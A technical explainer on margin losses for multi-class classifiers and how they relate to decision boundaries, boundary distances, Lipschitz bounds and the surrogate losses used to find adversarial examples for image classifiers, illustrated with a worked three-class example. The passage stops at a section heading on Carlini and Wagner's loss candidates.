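# Margin losses for multi-class classifiers and their use in finding decision boundaries and adversarial examples

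## How the margin of a classifier with many classes is defined

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Classifiers with more than two classes usually compute a score for every class and choose the one with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the correct class ties for the highest score. The inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary.

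Researchers use the margin to construct loss functions, which an optimisation procedure tries to minimise. Minimising such a loss can move an input towards or across the decision boundary, which is one way to find adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers use other margin losses to train classifiers. All these losses use the same short definition of the margin, but papers differ in the sign, scale and name they use for it.

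### Inputs, logits and the predicted class

A classifier's input x is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale picture of h by w pixels as a vector with h × w entries, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture needs three entries per pixel. The network's layers turn this vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit of class k is written z_k, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

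Logits can take any real value, so they do not behave like probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to one. Softmax also keeps the classes in the same order as their scores. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that finding the highest-ranked class therefore doesn't require computing the softmax.

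In deep learning, the logits are the values that go into the softmax, but in statistics "logit" means the log-odds of a probability, log(p / (1 − p)). *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) warns about this double use. The log-odds also appear in smoothed forms of the margin.

Consider a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, whose inputs have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Its logits are

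z_A = 3, z_B = 1 + 2x₁, z_C = 6x₂

and the correct class is A. At the origin, where both coordinates are zero, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts A, which is right. A real image classifier has thousands of coordinates, and its logits do not change along straight lines, but in this small case anyone can check the numbers by hand.

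### Perturbations and norms

A perturbation, δ (delta), is the change that somebody adds to an input, so that the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. Saying that a perturbation is "slight" requires a measure of its size, and this is the job of a norm. Carlini and Wagner list three norms in wide use:

- L0 counts the coordinates that change at all.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
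- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0.4) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. For example, changing every pixel of a picture by 0.01 is a tiny step in L∞ but the largest possible one in L0. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

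The boundary distance of an input is the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that moves it to the decision boundary. This distance is measured between inputs, unlike the margin, which is a difference between outputs.

### The definition, and why it uses the highest rival

For an input x with correct class y, the margin is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max_{j ≠ y} z_j(x)

The strongest rival is the wrong class with the highest logit. At the origin of the example, the strongest rival is B, so the margin is m = 3 − 1 = 2. The margin is also the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and that of any wrong class. Here A's logit is 2 higher than B's and 3 higher than C's, so the margin is 2.

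Wang and Scott (2023), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, trace this smallest-gap version to Crammer and Singer (2001) and remark that the field has no consensus on how to extend the margin from two classes to many. With two classes there is only one gap, but with more, the definition must specify how the rival classes affect the margin. Work on adversarial examples usually uses the smallest gap, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still describes it as a common score for selecting training inputs.

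The margin uses the maximum of the other classes' logits because the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A prediction is correct if the correct class's logit exceeds all the others, which it does if it exceeds the largest of them. A logit that exceeds the mean or the sum of the others does not necessarily exceed each of them, as a few inputs to the three-class example show.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Logits of A, B, C | Predicted class | Margin m | z_A minus mean of rivals | z_A minus sum of rivals |
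|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | A | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 3, 1.6, 2.4 | A | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 3, 2.8, 0.6 | A | 0.2 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| (0, 0.6) | 3, 1, 3.6 | C | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.6 |

At (0, 0.6) the classifier wrongly predicts C, yet A's logit is still above the mean of its rivals' logits, because B's low logit pulls the mean down. The problem is worse with a thousand classes, where one rival among 999 hardly changes the mean. Subtracting the sum of the rivals' logits causes the opposite error, giving negative values at two inputs that the classifier gets right. The result also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, even though the predicted class and the probabilities stay the same. For example, adding 10 to every logit at the origin lowers the value in the last column from 2 to −8.

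Some authors instead compare the correct class's score with a fixed threshold. *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings* (2015) studies classifiers that decide by weighted vote. It distinguishes a multi-class margin that follows the true decision rule from a relaxed margin, which is the correct class's vote share minus a threshold 1/ω. With ω = 2, a correct class that gets 40% of the vote against 35% and 25% wins, but its relaxed margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

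Taking the maximum discards information. *Generalization error for multi-class margin classification* (2007) keeps the whole list of gaps, which at the origin would be (2, 3), and each loss can use the list differently. One boosting loss in that paper is the square of 1 minus the smallest gap, so minimizing it moves the margin towards 1. Wang and Scott cite a result by Tewari and Bartlett that convex losses based on the smallest gap alone are never "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimizing them does not guarantee the classifier with the fewest errors. This matters for training, but does not affect the use of m to tell which side of the boundary an input is on.

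### How the decision boundary fits together

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the decision boundary for class y as the set of inputs where the margin m is zero. Since m is the smallest of the gaps between the correct class's score and each rival's score, it is zero only where at least one gap is zero and none is negative. The boundary therefore consists of pieces, each containing the inputs where the correct class ties with a particular rival and no other class scores higher.

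In the example, A ties with B along the vertical line x₁ = 1 and with C along the horizontal line x₂ = 0.5, but only part of each line is part of A's decision boundary. At (1, 0.8), A and B both have a logit of 3, but C has 4.8, so the margin is −1.8 and the input lies well inside the region of errors. The classifier predicts A where x₁ < 1 and x₂ < 0.5. The boundary of that region has two straight edges that meet at the corner (1, 0.5), where all three logits equal 3.

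*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the general case for classifiers whose logits are linear in the input. The region of a class is a convex polyhedron, and each face is part of its boundary with one rival class. For a neural network, the faces bend and the region is no longer a polyhedron, but its boundary still consists of points where the class ties with a rival for the highest logit.

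In the example, B and C also tie along the line 1 + 2x₁ = 6x₂. Beyond the corner, where both logits exceed 3, the predicted class changes from B to C across this line. Both predictions are wrong, so m is negative on both sides and the line is not part of the decision boundary for A. Inside A's region, the line separates the inputs whose second-largest logit is B's from those whose second-largest logit is C's.

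The point nearest the origin on the boundary with B is (1, 0), at distance 1, and the nearest on the boundary with C is (0, 0.5), at distance 0.5. The L2 and L∞ norms give the same distances because each shortest path runs along one coordinate. B has the second-highest logit at the origin, but the boundary with C is closer because the logit of C rises by 6 per unit of x₂, while the logit of B rises by only 2 per unit of x₁. To find the nearest boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore divide the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other logit by a measure of how fast that gap closes, instead of choosing the class with the second-highest logit.

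### Margins in logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

A classifier can report its results as logits, as probabilities or as the logarithms of probabilities. The margin is the same number for logits and log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p_k = z_k − log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The last term, the normaliser, is the same for every class. When one subtracts the log-probability of the strongest rival r from that of the correct class, it cancels:

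log p_y − log p_r = z_y − z_r = m

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that the softmax normalizer cancels when the log-probability of any class is subtracted from that of another, leaving the difference between their logits. At the origin, the log-probabilities of A and B are about −0.17 and −2.17, so they differ by 2, as the logits do. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) derive the same identity from the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Adding the log-probability of the strongest rival, r, to this loss gives z_r − z_y, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

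Plain probabilities behave differently. The gap between them is

p_y − p_r = (exp(z_y) − exp(z_r)) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

and the normaliser stays in the denominator. The sign always agrees with the sign of m, so both versions have the same decision boundary. The size does not carry over. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, note that the logit version has no bounds, whereas a difference of two probabilities has to lie between −1 and 1. With only two classes, a logit margin of 10 already corresponds to a probability gap of 0.9999, and doubling the margin to 20 adds less than 0.0001.

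The probability gap also depends on classes ranked below second. Moving from the origin to (0, 0.1) raises the logit of C from 0 to 0.6 and leaves those of A and B unchanged, so m stays at 2, but the probability gap falls from 0.730 to 0.705. *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning* (2025) gives the derivatives of such a gap with respect to each logit. At the origin, its formulas yield about 0.228 for A, −0.198 for B and −0.031 for C, whereas the derivatives of the logit margin are 1, −1 and 0. The better measure depends on the search. Xie and colleagues favour the probability gap as an attack objective because it takes all the logits into account.

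### What adding and multiplying do

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the margin m, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Logits of 103, 101 and 100 give the same margin and the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the converse fact that probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant. Since that constant does not affect the differences between logits, one can compute the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities alone, provided that the computer has not rounded the smaller probabilities to zero.

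Multiplying every logit by a positive number s multiplies the margin m by s. Doubling the logits at the origin from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the margin from 2 to 4. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order at each input, so the predictions and the decision boundary do not change. The probability of A, however, rises from 0.844 to about 0.980. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that scaling the logits up never lowers the softmax probability of the top class.

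A margin of 4 in one network and 2 in another is, by itself, little evidence of which network is harder to fool. Doubling all of a classifier's scores makes it look more confident, but every perturbation that fools the original classifier also fools the doubled one.

### The gradient, and what happens at a tie

A search that moves an input needs to know how m responds to each coordinate. This is the gradient ∇m, the vector of rates of change. As long as a single class r is the strongest rival, m equals z_y − z_r in the neighbourhood of the input, and

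∇m = ∇z_y − ∇z_r

At the origin, the logit of A has gradient (0, 0) and the logit of B has gradient (2, 0), so ∇m = (−2, 0) and the margin falls fastest in the direction of increasing x₁. A search that follows this direction moves toward the boundary with B, which is twice as far away as the boundary with C. Class C affects the gradient only where its logit is the largest among the classes other than A, as at (0.3, 0.4), where ∇m = (0, −6).

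Where two rivals tie, the formula gives two different gradients. At (0, 1/6), both B and C have a logit of 1, and the margin m is 2. If x₂ increases from there, C becomes the strongest rival and m falls at a rate of 6. If x₂ decreases, B is the strongest rival and m does not change. The margin is therefore continuous at the tie but not differentiable. Automatic differentiation software returns one of the two gradients or an average of them. Exact ties are rare in practice. A more common problem is a search that keeps stepping back and forth across the tie and gets a different direction each time.

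Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, found the gradients of the logit margin unstable when they trained networks with it, and replaced the maximum with a smooth substitute. In the sign convention that makes correct predictions positive, their soft margin is

m_soft = z_y − log Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(z_j)

and it satisfies m_soft ≤ m ≤ m_soft + log(K − 1) for K classes. At the origin m_soft is about 1.69, and the true margin of 2 lies between this and 2.38. The soft margin is also the statistical logit of the correct class, log(p_y / (1 − p_y)), as the derivation in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* makes clear. At the tie between B and C its gradient is (−1, −3), a blend of the two candidates.

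With three or more classes, the smoothing can make the margin nonzero on the true boundary. This is because m_soft is zero when the correct class has a probability of one half, but the most probable class can have a probability below that. At (0, 0.5), which is on the true boundary, m_soft is about −0.13. The difference between m_soft and the unsmoothed margin can be as large as log(K − 1), or 6.9 for a thousand classes.

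### Signs and names in the literature

Many papers define the margin the other way round, as the highest rival logit minus the correct one. Ding and colleagues do so under the name "logit margin loss", and so do Kanai and colleagues, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025). In the example, their value at the origin is −2. The reversed sign is convenient for training, where a loss should be high when the classifier does badly, and for attacks that try to increase a loss. Converting a formula between the two conventions means changing the sign and swapping "maximise" and "minimise", and it is easy to forget one of these steps.

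Papers also disagree about ties. Ding and colleagues, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* count an input with m = 0 as an error, while Kanai and colleagues count it as correct. The choice would hardly matter for ordinary inputs, but a search that aims for the boundary will produce inputs with a margin at or very near zero, so its success rate can depend on the convention. Kanai and colleagues also use the name "logit margin" only for the absolute value of m, so an input on the wrong side of the boundary by 2 has the same logit margin as one on the right side by 2.

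The word "margin" alone is the most ambiguous of these terms. Xu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) use it for the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and call the gap in scores the "logit margin". The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling the distance the "input margin" and the gap in scores the "class margin". At the origin, the classifier with three classes has an input margin of 0.5 and a class margin of 2.

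## What a gap in scores says about distance to the boundary

Converting a margin into a distance to the boundary requires knowing how fast the logits change as the input moves. Even within a single classifier, an input with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary. In the three-class example, the input (0, 0.2) has logits of 3, 1 and 1.2, so its margin is 1.8. The input (0.4, 0) has logits of 3, 1.8 and 0, so its margin is 1.2. But (0, 0.2) is closer to the boundary, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.5, because the logit of C rises three times as fast as that of B.

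### How training inflates the logits

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. Moving the boundary away from the training inputs can reduce this loss, but so can multiplying all the logits by a large number, which doesn't move the boundary. At the origin in the example, multiplying every logit by 10 cuts the loss from about 0.170 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

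Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, argue that once ordinary training has an input on the right side of the boundary, it can widen the gap in scores by increasing the weights, without moving the boundary. In a simple network, larger weights produce larger logits. In a ResNet, a common type of image network with shortcuts around its layers, the weights of the final layer can still grow. As the loss vanishes, so does its gradient, and training then does little to move the boundary further from the input.

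As a result, the same margin can mean different things in different networks. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, studied networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They called an image vulnerable if an L∞ perturbation of at most 8/255 changed its predicted class. The margin below which 95% of the vulnerable images fell was 1.69 in one network and 11.04 in another, so a margin of 5 would suggest that an image is not vulnerable in the first network but would give no such reassurance in the second.

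### The first-order estimate of the distance

Dividing the gap in logits by the rate at which it closes removes the effect of scale. For a rival class j, write the gap as g_j = z_y − z_j. For a small perturbation δ,

g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x) · δ

The correct class ties with j when the left side is zero, so δ has to satisfy ∇g_j(x) · δ = −g_j(x). The shortest such δ points in the direction that closes the gap fastest for its length, and its length is

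d_j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm, explained below. The estimated boundary distance is the smallest d_j over all the wrong classes. For the L2 norm, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula from the distance between a point and a flat surface that touches the boundary.

At the origin, the formula gives 2/2 = 1 for B and 3/6 = 0.5 for C, which are the true distances. The boundary with C is nearer even though B is the strongest rival, so the minimum has to be taken over all the rivals. Liu and Chan therefore loop over the classes to compute the gradient of each logit. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would also multiply the gaps and the gradients by 10, so the estimates would not change.

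### Dual norms

The dual norm of a gradient g, written ‖g‖_*, is the largest value of g · δ over all perturbations δ whose norm is at most 1. It is the fastest rate at which the gap can change per unit of perturbation length, measured in that norm. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses this fact in the form of Hölder's inequality, |g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_* ‖δ‖, to derive the distance estimate for any norm, and notes that the estimate is exact for a linear model.

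The dual of the L_p norm is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In practice three cases matter:

- For L2 perturbations, the dual norm is L2 again.
- For L∞ perturbations, it is L1, the sum of the absolute values, because every coordinate can move by the full amount at once.
- For L1 perturbations, it is L∞, because the most efficient use of a fixed total change is to spend it all on the steepest coordinate.

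The gradients at the origin each have only one nonzero entry, so the choice of norm makes no difference there. The norm matters at (2, 0), where the logits are 3, 5 and 0. Suppose the correct class is B. The gap between B and C is 5 and its gradient is (2, −6), which has an L1 norm of 8, an L2 norm of about 6.32 and an L∞ norm of 6. The distance to the tie with C is therefore 5/8 = 0.625 in L∞, about 0.79 in L2 and about 0.83 in L1. The L∞ perturbation (−0.625, 0.625) brings the logits of B and C to 3.75 each.

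Such differences are far larger for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the L1 norm of a gradient can be as much as √3072, or about 55, times its L2 norm. Using the wrong norm in the denominator can therefore make the distance estimate wrong by the same factor.

### When the logits curve

The estimate uses only the slope at the starting point, so it can be too large or too small if the slope changes along the way. Suppose the example's inputs have coordinates between 0 and 2, and replace C's logit with 6x₂ + 24x₂². Its value and slope at the origin are the same as before, so the estimate is still 0.5, but A and C now tie at x₂ = 0.25. If C's logit is instead 6x₂/(1 + x₂), it flattens out as x₂ grows, and the tie moves to x₂ = 1.

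*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that dividing the gap by the slope significantly underestimated the distance to the boundary in trained networks, except for inputs closer than 0.01 to it. Searching along the gradient's direction for the point where the prediction changes gave a much better approximation, though the paper advises against searching only in that direction. Xu and colleagues object to training classifiers on the gap-over-slope estimate because they consider it inaccurate when computed at the unperturbed input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the estimate in a search, recomputing it after each step.

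### A guaranteed lower bound

A bound that holds for every perturbation requires a limit on the slope everywhere. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose that each logit z_k has such a constant, L_k, for the chosen norm. A perturbation δ can then lower z_y by at most L_y‖δ‖ and raise z_j by at most L_j‖δ‖, so

z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) ≥ z_y(x) − z_j(x) − (L_y + L_j)‖δ‖

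The right side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than (z_y − z_j)/(L_y + L_j). The smallest of these ratios over all other classes j is therefore a lower bound on the boundary distance. In the original example, the constants of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 6, and the bound is the smaller of 2/2 and 3/6, or 0.5. Kanai and colleagues use a simpler version, which divides the margin by L_y plus the largest constant of any class. It gives 2/6, or about 0.33.

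Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove a version that needs only one constant. Suppose that the whole list of logits is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm. If a perturbation changes z_y by a and z_j by b, then √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The gap changes by |a − b|, which is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and reaches this maximum when one logit falls by as much as the other rises. No gap can therefore shrink by more than √2 L‖δ‖₂, and

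boundary distance ≥ m / (√2 L)

In the example, L is 6, so the bound is 2/(6√2), or about 0.24, which is less than half the true distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this guarantee and states it for a general norm, with a constant c in place of √2.

### Why the guarantee is usually loose

A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even far from the input. With the logit 6x₂ + 24x₂², the slope of C is 6 at the origin but 102 at x₂ = 2. The guaranteed distance falls to 3/102, or about 0.03, although the true distance is 0.25.

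Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, so Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the constant of each layer and multiply these bounds together. The product can exceed the network's true constant because it allows for a perturbation that every layer amplifies as much as it can, and a real network may have no such perturbation.

They measured how much each of these simplifications loosened the bound in a small image classifier with ordinary training. Replacing the exact constant for the whole network with the calculated limit made the bound about 39.9 times smaller. Using one constant for all inputs, instead of one for the neighbourhood of each input, made it only a further 1.13 times smaller. The bound from the local constants was 1.82 times smaller than the perturbations that an attack found. (The exact constants are estimates, from the steepest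 gradients they could find.) The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while the median perturbation found was 0.97. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layers' limits. In a network they trained to have a better guarantee, the three factors were only 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

### An upper bound from a misclassified input

If a classifier labels x correctly but misclassifies x + δ, the straight line between them crosses the decision boundary, so the distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖δ‖. This upper bound holds even if the search for δ was poor, but a poor search gives a looser bound.

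*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses such bounds to compare groups of inputs. For each group, it calculates the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose adversarial example, as found, is further away than a threshold. Since the true distances may be shorter, these shares can overstate a group's robustness but never understate it.

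The three versions of C's logit show how the quantities differ at the origin. The lower bounds use a separate constant for each class, and the upper bounds come from misclassified inputs at x₂ = 0.6, 0.3 and 1.1.

| Logit of C | True distance | First-order estimate | Lipschitz lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6x₂ + 24x₂² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
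| 6x₂/(1 + x₂) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the middle row, an input at distance 0.3 is misclassified, so the estimate of 0.5 is too high. In the last row the estimate is too low, but we can't tell this from either bound.

### Effective margins and accuracy under attack

Liu and Chan call the first-order estimate in the L2 norm the "effective margin". They studied networks that are linear within small regions of the input space, so the estimate is exact if the nearest boundary point is in the same region as the input. They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They attacked both with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly follows a gradient while keeping the perturbation within a limit. The L∞ limit was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. In the table, weight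 decay is a penalty on large weights, and adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs.

| Data | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean effective margin (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard, weight decay 0.0001 | 98.3% | 4.7% | 0.79 |
| MNIST | Standard, weight decay 0.01 | 96.5% | 48.4% | 1.31 |
| MNIST | Penalty on the logits' gradients | 97.5% | 87.6% | 2.24 |
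| MNIST | Adversarial, weight decay 0.001 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, weight decay 0.0001 | 83.0% | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty on the logits' gradients | 69.8% | 16.4% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, weight decay 0.0001 | 63.6% | 32.6% | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, weight decay 0.01 | 34.7% | 23.0% | 1.22 |

Accuracy under attack mostly rises with the effective margin, and it varies far more among the MNIST networks in the table than ordinary accuracy does. The network in the last row is an exception, since it has the largest effective margin of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table but misclassifies most images even without an attack. An MNIST network trained with a different loss was more extreme, with a mean effective margin of 3.21 and an accuracy of 17.8%. An average distance is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy. The comparison also mixes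 norms, because the effective margin is an L2 distance and the attacks had L∞ limits.

### Histograms of logit margins

Kanai and colleagues examined the distribution of unscaled margins on the CIFAR-10 training images, using an 18-layer network. After adversarial training, the histogram of margins on perturbed images had two peaks, one at large positive margins and one near zero. Four methods that give more weight to images near the boundary, or otherwise adapt training to each image, produced a single, sharper peak near zero. These methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones.

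Most of these methods looked better than plain adversarial training when attacked with projected gradient descent. But all four did worse than it against Auto-Attack, a stronger collection of attacks, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Plain adversarial training classified 48.0% of test images correctly, while the four methods classified 46.9%, 39.6%, 37.7% and 37.2%. However, MART, the best of the four, did slightly better than plain adversarial training on two other datasets.

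Margins alone could not show which network's images were closer to the boundary, because the networks' slopes might also have differed. Kanai and colleagues therefore counted the images whose margin was less than 8/255 times the sum of the gradient norm of the correct class's logit and the largest gradient norm of any class's logit. Networks with more such images in the test set were less accurate under Auto-Attack. The count does not certify that the remaining images are robust, because the slope near an image can be steeper than the slope at the image itself.

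### Ranking inputs within one network

Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether images with larger margins are further from the boundary of the same network. They examined 32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, to resist attacks. To measure L∞ distances for the 10,000 test images, they used the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and stays close to the original image. These distances are upper bounds, but the share of images with measured distances above 8/255 differed from the accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

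Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. In those networks, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the others. The margin therefore takes very little computation and is a useful way to choose images for closer inspection, at least in networks with this kind of training.

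Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee such agreement, because it only limits how large the margin can be at a given distance. In the original three-class example, the margin is never more than 6 times the distance. The point (0, 0.2) has a margin of 1.8 at a distance of 0.3, and (0.4, 0) has a margin of 1.2 at a distance of 0.5. Both satisfy the limit, but the point with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

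The two remaining networks, from Ding and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, were trained with methods that aim to increase the boundary distance itself. Their correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43, and the 95% threshold flagged about 83% of their non-vulnerable images. A small additional network, trained to predict the distance using each classifier's internal features, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

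## Choosing a loss that pushes an input across the boundary

Searches for adversarial examples follow the gradient of a surrogate loss, which stands in for the error count and changes with every step, so it can show whether a small step has helped before the prediction changes. The error count itself stays at zero until the input crosses the decision boundary. The table lists five common surrogates, where r is the strongest rival class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits.

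| Loss | Formula | The search tries to |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | raise it |
| Margin | m = z_y − z_r | lower it |
| Margin cut off at −κ | max(m, −κ) | lower it |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | −m / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | raise it |
| Probability margin | p_y − p_r | lower it |

### Which logits each loss moves

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇(−log p_y) = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j

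A step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises each other logit with a weight equal to that class's probability. All the weights approach zero as the correct class's probability, p_y, approaches 1, so the gradient vanishes when the classifier is confident and correct.

The gradient of the margin m is ∇z_y − ∇z_r, which involves only two logits and weights them the same way whatever the model's confidence. It is zero only where both logits have the same gradient with respect to the input, and minimizing m keeps moving the input after it has crossed the boundary. Cutting the margin off at −κ leaves the gradient unchanged while m is above −κ and makes it zero once m reaches −κ.

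DLR comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a loss that, like the prediction itself, stays the same when someone adds a constant to all the logits or multiplies them by a positive number. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and is positive once it is wrong. Writing d for z_y − z_(3), its gradient at a correctly classified input is

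∇DLR = [−(z_r − z_(3))∇z_y + d ∇z_r − m ∇z_(3)] / d²

A step along this gradient raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and lowers the logits of the correct class and the class in third place. The gradient vanishes if the correct class falls to third place, where the ratio is always 1, but by then the search has succeeded. DLR needs at least three classes. It is also a poor measure of closeness to the boundary, since logits of 3, 2.9 and 2.9 give a DLR of −1, as do logits of 3, 0 and 0.

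For the probability margin, Xie and colleagues show that the direction of search is a weighted sum of two gradients:

∇(p_r − p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r)

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, which moves the input away from the correct class, and the second moves it towards the strongest rival. If both weights were 1, the sum would be the search direction for the logit margin. Any other class i has a weight of (p_y − p_r)p_i, so these classes influence the search early on, but their influence shrinks to zero as the input nears the boundary. The gradient vanishes when either p_y or p_r is close to 1.

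At the origin of the three-class example, where the logits are 3, 1 and 0, the four directions of search differ considerably.

| Loss | Weights on the logits of A, B, C | Direction of search in (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | (0.228, 0.252) |
| Margin, with or without the cut-off | −1, 1, 0 | (2, 0) |
| DLR | −0.111, 0.333, −0.222 | (0.667, −1.333) |
| Probability margin | −0.228, 0.198, 0.031 | (0.395, 0.184) |

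Suppose a search may change each coordinate by at most 0.6, and each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. With cross-entropy or the probability margin, both coordinates rise together and the input enters C's region at (0.5, 0.5). With the margin, only x₁ rises, and the search ends at (0.6, 0), where the margin is 0.8 and the input is still classified correctly. DLR fails too, because it also lowers x₂, which moves the input away from the nearest boundary. The margin and DLR searches can both succeed if they start from a random point or attack each rival class separately.

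### The cut-off and the confidence parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier predict a chosen class t. They minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the loss max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ). The version of this loss in the first table is for a search that accepts any wrong class.

The example shows why the cut-off is useful. Let C be the target, let only x₂ change, and measure the size of the change as x₂². With the plain gap, the quantity to minimise is x₂² + c(3 − 6x₂). Its minimum is at x₂ = 3c, which is far beyond the boundary when c is large. With the gap cut off at zero, the minimum is at x₂ = 0.5, on the boundary, for every c of at least 1/6.

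A positive κ moves the stopping point further past the boundary. With κ = 1, the push ends at x₂ = 0.667, where C leads A by 1. But κ is measured in logits, so its effect depends on their scale. If every logit were ten times as large, κ = 1 would end the push at x₂ = 0.517. A value of κ that suits one network may therefore be far too small or too large for another.

The extra distance is worthwhile when the adversarial example has to fool a second network that the attacker can't search directly. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and made adversarial examples for the first. The share that also fooled the second rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used a defence called defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

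The cut-off stops the loss from pushing an input any further once it has gone far enough. Unlike a two-sided squared loss, it doesn't pull back an input that has gone too far.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven candidates

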